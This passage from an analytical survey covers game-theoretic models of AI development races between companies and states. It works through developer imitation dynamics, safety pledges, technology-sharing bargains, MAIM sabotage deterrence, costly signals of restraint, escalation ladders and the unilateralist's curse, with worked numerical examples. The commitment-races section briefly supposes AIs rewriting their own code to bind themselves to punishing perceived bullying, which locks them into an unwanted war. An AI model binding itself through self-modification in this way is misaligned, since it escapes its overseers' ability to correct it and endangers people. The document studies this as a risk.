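The players in these models work out the consequences of their choices in advance, but real developers may copy whoever seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to find which strategies would spread in that case. In its model, developers from a large population race in pairs. A careful developer takes every precaution, while a careless one takes none and works s times as fast, but loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more than they do, and occasionally switch strategies at random.

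If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income earned along the way or the cost of precautions. Let s be 1.5. In the time that two careful developers need to win one prize between them, a careless developer can finish one and a half races. Average payoffs, measured in prizes, are then roughly as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer** | 0.5 | 0 |
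| **Careless developer** | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Two careful developers earn more than two careless ones when 0.5 is greater than 0.75 × (1 − p), or when p is above one third. But imitation favours whichever habit earns more against an even mix of both. Against that mix, a careful developer averages 0.25 and a careless one 1.125 × (1 − p), so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 0.25/1.125, or about 78 per cent.

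Han and colleagues call the range between 33 and 78 per cent the dilemma zone, where developers would earn more if all of them were careful but carelessness takes over. For a speed advantage s, the zone runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). Below the zone, carelessness spreads and the group earns more from it. Above it, developers become careful without regulation, although this safe region disappears as each race gains participants.

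The dilemma zone contains two different games. At a risk of 60 per cent, a developer facing a careful rival gets 0.6 by being careless and 0.5 by being careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 per cent, a developer does better by being careful if its rival is careful too, which makes it an assurance game. Carelessness still spreads at risks up to 78 per cent because the only careful developer in a race does so badly.

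Retaliation deters cheating only if it comes while the cheat still has something to lose. It helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes no difference in a short race in the model by Han and colleagues, which includes developers who start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The careless developer gains a head start in the first round, and that is enough to win the prize once both are working at the same speed.

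Careful and retaliating developers do much better in a long race, where most income comes from products sold along the way. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be more cautious than serves their interests.

In the basic model, only the careless developer bears the risk of disaster. Han and colleagues report that the results do not change when competitors share the risk. This is probably because, under the model's payoffs, a careful developer that meets a careless one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in a disaster. As in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, no outcome is much worse than losing. The model is therefore better suited to failed products and lost investments than to human extinction.

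### Pledges with sanctions

A regulator could try to solve the dilemma by punishing all carelessness. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can slow down careless ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but lose some speed themselves. Strong punishment can make carefulness spread throughout the dilemma zone, but also where the risk is low and developers would jointly earn more by going faster. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding careful rivals with help that speeds up their work improves safety without this side effect.

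To punish only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would need to know the risk, which may not become clear until people are already using the technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) propose letting each of two developers choose whether to offer a safety pledge before a race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. Developers who then break it face a sanction, while those who refuse to pledge can take risks without one.

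A developer can offer to pledge, keep its word, and work carelessly if its rival refuses. When the risk is 60 per cent, two such developers get 0.5 each. A developer who refuses gets only 0.3, because everyone it meets is careless too, so pledging spreads. When the risk is 20 per cent, two pledgers still get 0.5 each but two refusers get 0.6 each, so refusal spreads. The switch happens at a risk of one third, which is also the level above which careful work gives the group a higher payoff. No regulator has to estimate the risk for this to happen.

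The sanction is meant to stop developers from pledging and then cheating. In one case Han and colleagues study, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race, and cheating dies out. If punishing instead slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving. Some cheats then survive, although pledges still reduce carelessness in the lower part of the dilemma zone.

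In the model, punishing only developers who break their pledges has two advantages over punishing all risk-taking. It avoids over-regulation at low risk when punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, and it produces more safety in the dilemma zone when punishment is less effective. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, which relieves developers of that burden.

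But "over-regulation" here means a loss to developers, because the model includes nobody else. If each disaster also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, carefulness would be better overall once the risk exceeded about 3 per cent, instead of 33. The developers' own payoffs would be unchanged, so they would still refuse to pledge when the risk was between 3 and 33 per cent. In that range, a sanction on all risk-taking would produce the carefulness that voluntary pledges can't. The case for pledges is therefore strongest when the people who take the risks also bear most of the losses.

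### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that evolutionary models leave out strategic choice and rely on selection to weed out unsafe developers. Their own model has two forward-looking states and gives the leader something to offer the other. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy safely. The model has no inspecting body, so the leader trades directly with the state behind it.

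In each period, a state can fund research that may produce a useful discovery. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the first state to reach it and lasting harm to the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard gives up research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the states go back to competing.

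The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for it. Accidents become less frequent because only one state is experimenting, but some danger remains because the leader continues its research at the same pace. Stafford and Trager treat accidents as limited losses that can happen repeatedly, so their results apply less directly to a catastrophe that would end the game.

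When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the bargain is easiest if the leader is far ahead, since a distant laggard has little reason to compete. When those benefits are larger, the bargain may require a moderate gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. Both are willing to trade only when the gap is two.

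In that example, lowering the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 removes the bargain. The laggard becomes easier to satisfy, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to make concessions in exchange for certainty. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, whereas in the simple models a bigger prize only makes racing more tempting.

Paying a laggard not to race sometimes fails where sharing technology with it would work. The laggard can take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, it pulls further ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point. The leader, anticipating that, will stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids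 this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In other cases, though, Stafford and Trager find that payments work and sharing does not.

The bargain can survive even if one side can't monitor the other. A laggard could research in secret while accepting the leader's technology, but it would have to pay for the research and risk an accident that exposed it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no recent discoveries may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has run out or is withholding something.

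The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Many states without nuclear weapons objected that this gave them nothing in return. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text of 1968 promised these states access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

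Stafford and Trager think this history fits their middle range, since several of the objecting states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they would refuse a deal. The evidence that technology-sharing itself prevented proliferation is mixed. They cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, and one in which countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances and security guarantees also gave many states a reason to do without a bomb.

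The comparison with AI is weakest on what to share. Nuclear inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, which ordinary power stations do not need. In Stafford and Trager's model, each technology transfer from the leader brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough it has promised not to pursue. The leader can accept this only because it expects to reach that breakthrough first.

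## Threats and promises between states

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that rejects the leader's terms can only go back to competing. A real government could also attack the leader's data centres or territory. War would cause losses on both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. He finds two convincing answers: they hide what they know, or they can't commit to keeping the bargain.

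### Why states fight when both would lose

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 15. The first state expects 45 from a war and the second 25, so both would be better off with any split that gives the first between 45 and 75.

Private information can make such a split impossible to find. If the first state puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and the second puts its own at 60, they expect 65 and 45 from a war. Those add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan judged the two sides' forces more accurately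 but could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

AI may make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

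The inability to commit can cause a war even when neither side hides anything. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. The following example uses his model with invented numbers.

A leader and a rival share benefits worth 100 a year, and each values a benefit one year away at 90 per cent of the same benefit today. The winner of a war would take all the benefits from then on, but the fighting would reduce them to 80 a year. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year, when it will have powerful AI.

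If the rival attacks now, each side can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year, which is worth 400 in total. Both would prefer to share the benefits equally forever, which is worth 500 to each. But from next year the leader could get 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year by fighting, so it would no longer accept 50. That leaves the rival at most 28 a year. Even if the leader gave up the whole 100 this year, waiting would be worth only

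100 + 0.9 × 280 = 352

to the rival. It therefore attacks, although both sides know all the facts and both would have preferred the equal split. For very patient states, Powell's condition for an attack is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2.

As Fearon explains, the rival in this example attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the leader was stronger, even if it does not expect the leader to attack it later. German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared what Russia would demand as its army grew.

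The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year for eight years, a war next year would still be worth 360 to the rival, or 324 in today's terms. Attacking now would be worth 400, so a payment of 76 from the leader this year would make up the difference. The leader could afford this payment and the smaller ones needed in later years, so neither side would have to fight.

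Repetition supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it does not help if one side can permanently eliminate the other, because the victim of a broken promise can't punish it later. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. This problem is harder than the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China, since Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only difficulty.

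This matters for AI only if AI can shift power that far and that fast. Fearon is sceptical. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, no AI lead would let a state win a war against a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. But Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

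### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that does not trust the leader's promises might stop the leader's AI project without starting a full war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage, starting with covert interference and escalating to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. The threat avoids Hunter Ash's objection that a state cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded, because the sabotage comes before the project is finished.

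Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, set out the preferences that the proposal requires. The rival must prefer risking war to being dominated, and the leader must prefer slower AI development to war. In a simple game with these preferences, the leader first decides whether to hold back or bid for dominance. If it bids, the rival decides whether to sabotage the project, which might start a war. The payoffs are invented:

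| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The bid succeeds | 100 | −100 |
| Sabotage stops the bid | −20 | 0 |
| Sabotage starts a war | −500 | −500 |

Suppose sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war and, if no war starts, an 80 per cent chance of stopping the bid. The rival's expected payoff is then −68 from sabotage and −100 from doing nothing, so its threat is credible. The leader's expected payoff from a bid is about −46, so it holds back.

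The risk of war is the main deterrent. Without it, the leader would gain 4 on average by bidding and hoping that the sabotage failed. RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman make a similar objection to MAIM, that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by losing it to an attack. But if the risk of war is above 17 per cent, the rival does better to accept domination than to carry out its threat. Deterrence in this example therefore requires a risk between about 1 and 17 per cent.

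For the threat to work, sabotage must also succeed often enough. If it stops only 40 per cent of bids, the rival is willing to strike only when the risk of war is below 9.1 per cent, but the leader is deterred only when that risk is above 9.4 per cent, so no level of risk makes the threat both credible and effective.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers could restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but AI development only slowed.

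Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They think such a delay would be useful because they see MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to set up a more verifiable arrangement. A few exercises are weak evidence about what real attacks could do, but the reply mostly shows that data centres are vulnerable now, and a leader that expected sabotage would have good reason to protect them.

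The rival must also detect a bid in time. MIRI notes that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the rival would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that laboratories have such poor security that capable states can already see inside them. That could let rivals know when to act before inspections begin, but deterrence would then depend on security staying poor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to covert attack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on states avoiding some of the defences that would protect their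 projects from attack.

Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help. But a laboratory can automate its research a little at a time, so no single step would clearly count as the trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice the collapse of a power grid, whereas research automation is gradual and hidden. MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Both are easier to monitor, but limiting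 them would delay some of AI's benefits.

The remaining objection is that the leader could deter the sabotage. It could promise massive retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. It could also strengthen its data centres. In the example, the promise of retaliation raises the risk of war and stronger data centres make sabotage less likely to succeed, so both weaken the rival's threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates the danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses and regular talks would make it more manageable. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that a state under attack would keep to the milder responses.

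### Promising restraint

A leader could instead try to convince its rival that it has no reason to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, even if it gained the power to do so. Their model has three moves:

1. The leader, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal that may be costly. Only the leader knows its type.
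2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the leader becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position.

Let a war cost each side 50. Exploiting dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival 200. If the leader does not exploit its position, both sides get 0. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leader pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later:

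| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Mobilizing troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a foreign military base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

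Sunk and instalment costs cannot distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would accept costs of up to 50 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 150, because peace also gives it the chance to exploit its dominance. Any cost too high for the aggressive leader would therefore be too high for the restrained one.

Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a leader that breaks its word. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by exploiting its dominance. Both types of leader make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which type it faces.

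Separating the types is harder, because an aggressive leader must prefer an immediate war to making the promise. The penalty must be at least 100 + 50 = 150, so that promising and then cheating is no better than war. The aggressive leader must also expect to lose at least 50 by leaving its dominance unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. Otherwise it would make the promise, keep it and avoid the war. Separation gives the rival more information but does not make peace more likely, because the rival then attacks any leader that refuses to promise.

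The penalty has to hurt a leader that has already become dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A state that no longer needs other countries may not care about its reputation with them, and a sum of money that looks enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven growth. One of their suggestions is to keep a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The leader could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. A dominant leader might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

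Intentions can shift as well as power. If a restrained leader has a probability p of becoming aggressive before it gains dominance, and the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive one, the rival waits only if

p ≤ cost of war / cost of being dominated.

In the example, the limit is 50/200, or 25 per cent. If each of the leader's next two governments had a 15 per cent chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 28 per cent, and the rival would attack even if it fully trusted the present government.

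These requirements assume that the leader is sure to become dominant. Patell and Guest stress that a real rival would doubt whether dominance was possible, whether the United States would achieve it, and whether the United States would use it against others. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance and, if it can, a 60 per cent chance that the leader will achieve it. The overall chance of a dominant leader is then 30 per cent. To keep the risk of being dominated below 25 per cent, the rival needs to be only 17 per cent confident of the leader's restraint, compared with 75 per cent if dominance were certain. If the chance of a dominant leader is below 25 per cent, the rival needs no assurance.

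This doubt about what AI can do makes restraint easier to promise, and it also weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose that in the sabotage game a completed project has only an even chance of bringing dominance. The rival then loses 50 on average if it does nothing and 59 if it attempts sabotage with a 10 per cent risk of war, so its threat is no longer credible.

Patell and Guest propose fairly ordinary measures, because a modest assurance might be enough. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. It could also allow more oversight of secret weapons programmes, although new rules for AI weapons might lead rivals to expect such weapons.

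Stronger guarantees would make it impossible for the leader to exploit its position, for instance through weapons that work only after an enemy attack. The rival would then have to verify both that the weapons had this limit and that the leader had no hidden weapons without it. Fearon describes another solution, in which a rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength so that a weaker state has less reason to attack. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain follows the same logic.

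### Racing to commit first

In the sabotage game, each side wants to commit first. If the rival first makes sabotage automatic, the leader does best not to make its bid. If the leader first makes war the automatic response to sabotage, the rival does best to let the bid go ahead. As in chicken, if both commit at the same time, the bid leads to sabotage and the sabotage leads to war.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a danger for any agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, even though they would benefit as a group from learning more first.

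Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Each regards a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use slightly different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, each treats the other's idea of a reasonable request as an attack, and their earlier choices lock them into a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo considers several objections. One is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early would push them to decide before they had thought it through. A second objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, that it might be harder for rivals to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain it less. Such fights also happen among people, especially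 when no authority can stop them. A third objection is that any AI foolish enough to accept the argument would be too foolish to do harm. He replies only that we should hope so but not count on it. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

The objection about rarity has some force for governments, which usually bind themselves through laws, treaties and military deployments. These take time, and rivals can often observe them. Automation could remove that delay. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also note that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would be useful for both cooperation and coercion.

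Promises of restraint do not conflict the way threats can. If the leader binds itself not to exploit its dominance and the rival binds itself not to sabotage a project that meets agreed conditions, neither loses because the other committed at the same time. But an automatic penalty for breaking such a promise could still take effect by mistake. Patell and Guest compare this kind of penalty to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A similar way to cancel an AI penalty would protect against false alarms, but a dominant state might use it to escape punishment.

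## Counting the expected cost: one step at a time or the whole game

Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes a party game in which every move can look worthwhile while the players pay more than the prize is worth. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder has to pay too. Suppose bids rise by five cents at a time, with Alder at 20 cents and Birch at 25. Alder loses 20 cents by quitting, but could win the dollar by bidding 30, for a profit of 70 cents. Birch then faces the same choice. When Alder has bid 95 cents and Birch a dollar, Alder still has a reason to bid $1.05, since winning would cut its loss from 95 cents to 5. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's remark that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

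Alder's reasoning leaves out Birch's reply. The bid of 30 cents wins the dollar only if Birch stops, and Birch has as much reason to continue as Alder had. In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) worked out how bidders would behave if they took such replies into account. In one equilibrium, once two people have bid, the lower bidder raises 90 per cent of the time. Raising costs another ten cents and has a 10 per cent chance of winning the dollar, so on average it gains nothing. In another equilibrium, the first bidder gets the dollar for five cents because everybody else expects a second bid to start a ruinous contest. No equilibrium gives the auctioneer an expected income above one dollar.

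Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation in real auctions may come from rational bidders failing to settle on the same equilibrium. This probably explains only part of the escalation. If bidders followed the 90 per cent rule, total payments would exceed a dollar in about 39 per cent of the auctions that reached a second bid, but would reach three dollars in only about 5 per cent. Payments seem to have run higher in Shubik's games, which he recommended playing when "spirits are high".

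Unlike a bidder in this auction, who can't take back a bid, an AI developer that has cut its safety testing can restore it, at least until the developer deploys the system or loses control of it. Past spending therefore does not trap the developer. If it keeps racing, the reason must be what it expects its rival to do next.

### A ladder of risk

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are racing to build a powerful AI. A safe win is worth 1 to a company, a safe loss 0.2, and a catastrophe 0. At first neither takes any risk and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. They take turns, and on each turn a company can move one step up, move one step down or stay where it is. Each step up adds five percentage points to the risk that the company's own win will end in catastrophe, and each step it is ahead of its rival adds 15 points to its chance of winning.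 Neither receives anything until the moves are over.

If Alder is on step a and Birch on step b, Alder wins with probability p = 0.5 + 0.15(a − b), and its expected payoff is

p(1 − 0.05a) + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − 0.05b).

Alder's first step raises its payoff to 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.6875, a gain of 0.0875. It also lowers Birch's payoff to 0.4735. Birch then takes a step of its own, because doing so raises its payoff to 0.57. The companies are level again, and each is 0.03 worse off than at the start.

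Alder then faces the same choice at a higher level of risk:

| Risk taken by both | Payoff to each | Gain from one more step if the rival stays put | Change if the rival matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.0875 | −0.03 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.0575 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.0275 | −0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.0035 | −0.03 |
| 75% | 0.15 | −0.0025 | −0.03 |

Another step stops raising a company's expected payoff only when both companies run a 75 per cent risk. By then each company's expected payoff has fallen from 0.60 to 0.15, even though every step raised the expected payoff of the company that took it. Counted one step at a time, Alder's fifteen steps gained it 0.68 and Birch's fifteen gained it 0.82. These gains add up to 1.50, but the companies lost 0.90 between them. The arithmetic for each step is correct, but it leaves out the harm that the rival's next step will do.

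Stepping back alone doesn't help. If Alder goes down to a 70 per cent risk while Birch stays at 75 per cent, Alder's payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.1375, because it loses more from its lower chance of winning than it gains from the added safety. If both step down, each gains 0.03.

### Including the rival's reply

Alder has been using step-by-step analysis, which judges each move by its expected value with the rival's behaviour held fixed. Whole-game analysis judges a strategy by the full sequence of moves and responses it leads to. Suppose Alder knows that Birch will match every step up and return every step down before the race ends. Alder is then choosing a level of risk for both companies. Every step up, including the first, would lower Alder's expected value by 0.03. If the companies are already at 75 per cent, Alder gains by starting to step down.

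Birch has a good reason to match a step up but a weaker reason to match a step down. If Alder drops to 70 per cent, Birch gets 0.1835 by staying at 75 and 0.18 by following. It follows only if it expects Alder to climb again otherwise, which would put both back at 0.15. Restraint works here, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, because a company that doesn't match its rival's restraint loses the benefit of it when the rival climbs again.

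The match does not have to be certain. Let z be the probability that the race ends before Birch can match Alder's first step, and suppose no further steps follow. The step pays if

0.0875z > 0.03(1 − z),

or when z is above about 26 per cent. At a shared risk of 50 per cent the threshold is 52 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is 90. A company that counts the reply therefore needs ever better odds of escaping it as the danger rises. But if both companies knew which turn was the last, restraint would unravel by backward induction, because the last mover would gain from a step its rival could not answer. Restraint lasts only while each side thinks another turn is likely.

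This is all consistent with Bayesian updating. Suppose Alder thinks Birch is equally likely to copy its moves or to stay put whatever happens. The first step then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.0875 − 0.5 × 0.03, or about 0.03, so Alder takes it. Birch matches it. A company that always stays put would not have done so, and Alder concludes by Bayes' rule that Birch is a copier. Another step would now lose 0.03, so Alder stops at a 5 per cent risk and then steps back down.

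A second version of Alder sees the same match but updates only its estimate of Birch's current position. It correctly concludes that Birch now runs a 5 per cent risk, asks what one more step would gain if Birch stayed there, and climbs to 75 per cent. Both versions use Bayes' rule, but the second mistakenly treats Birch's response as fixed, and no amount of evidence about Birch's current position can correct that mistake. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to how Birch would reply to each possible move, and game theory provides a way to work out those replies.

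Step-by-step analysis gives the right answer when the rival will not respond. If Birch were going to climb whatever Alder did, Alder would do best to climb too. But assuming that Birch will not respond can also make Alder too pessimistic about withdrawing. At a shared risk of 75 per cent, a complete withdrawal would lower Alder's payoff from 0.15 to 0.05 if Birch stayed where it was. With no rival close behind, however, Birch would do best to cut its own risk to 15 per cent, and Alder would then get 0.21. Birch would have to believe that Alder would stay out, because Alder could gain by climbing again once Birch had cut its risk.

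### One country's calculation

The pseudonymous forum writer niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to settle by calculation whether the United States should race. The method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain quantity and averages the results. Extinction is worth 0, and a future in which a joint international project safely builds transformative AI is worth 1. The main inputs have these averages:

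| Who builds transformative AI | Extinction risk | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with no American competitor | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A joint international project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the simulation, racing averages 0.754 and staying out averages 0.722, which surprised niplav. The averages imply that the United States wins only about 53 per cent of the races, although niplav thinks it is about a year ahead. A one-year lead makes little difference because the simulation draws each country's finishing date separately from a range spanning decades. If the United States won 80 per cent of the time, racing would average about 0.81.

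A higher overall risk of extinction need not change which option is better. The calculation uses a risk of 10 per cent, but Niplav's personal estimate was about 55 per cent, which multiplies the odds of extinction by eleven. If the odds rise by the same factor when China builds the AI, racing is still worth more, at 0.33 compared with 0.29 for staying out.

The result is much more sensitive to how the two countries affect each other. Niplav assumes that China would take four more years and run five percentage points less risk without a competitor, but in the model the risk within a race does not depend on how hard either side pushes. The advantage of racing would disappear if mutual escalation added 3.7 percentage points to the winner's extinction risk, which is less than one step on Alder and Birch's ladder. It would also disappear if American restraint lowered China's risk by about nine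 points instead of five.

Niplav then supposes that the United States gives up racing and tries to persuade China to join an international project. This is worth 0.748 with a 10 per cent chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance. The break-even point is about 13 per cent. The United States could also race unless China agreed to join, an option the calculation omits because it treats restraint as unconditional. On niplav's numbers, that policy is worth 0.754 + 0.226q, where q is the chance of agreement, so it beats unconditional racing at any q above zero. At 10 per cent it is worth 0.777. This assumes that a country can race without spoiling the negotiations, which may be false.

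In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the claims needed to justify racing. One is that the United States could build an AI that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. Another is that trying to build it would still be the best option after other countries had reacted. The second claim could be false even if the first is true and American dominance would be good, because the attempt may provoke a rival project or an attack. Mateusz points out that ending the race ahead of China would not prove that racing was the best option, since a country can gain on its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. If the technology does not bring dominance, both countries could be left in a standoff like the nuclear one, with more dangerous weapons than before.

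Counting rivals' reactions does not always favour restraint. In a discussion of the forum essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 race model, argued that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave both countries less time for safety work when it mattered most. Another participant, Larks, suggested three ways this might not happen. China might gain a large enough lead to be careful, it might pause as well, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two were less likely than a tighter race. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close. Both were analysing the whole game, but they disagreed about how China would respond. Shulman favoured an agreement between governments, which would avoid the problem.

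### When well-meaning actors misjudge the risk

In the ladder example, both companies know the risks exactly and selfish incentives drive them upwards. Actors can also take dangerous steps too often when none of them is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each carry out an initiative alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want to act only if it would benefit everyone, but their estimates of the benefit differ slightly. The person with the most favourable estimate decides for the whole group, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

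Suppose five AI companies each consider releasing a system whose true value to the world is −1. Each estimates this value with an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one company has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58 per cent.

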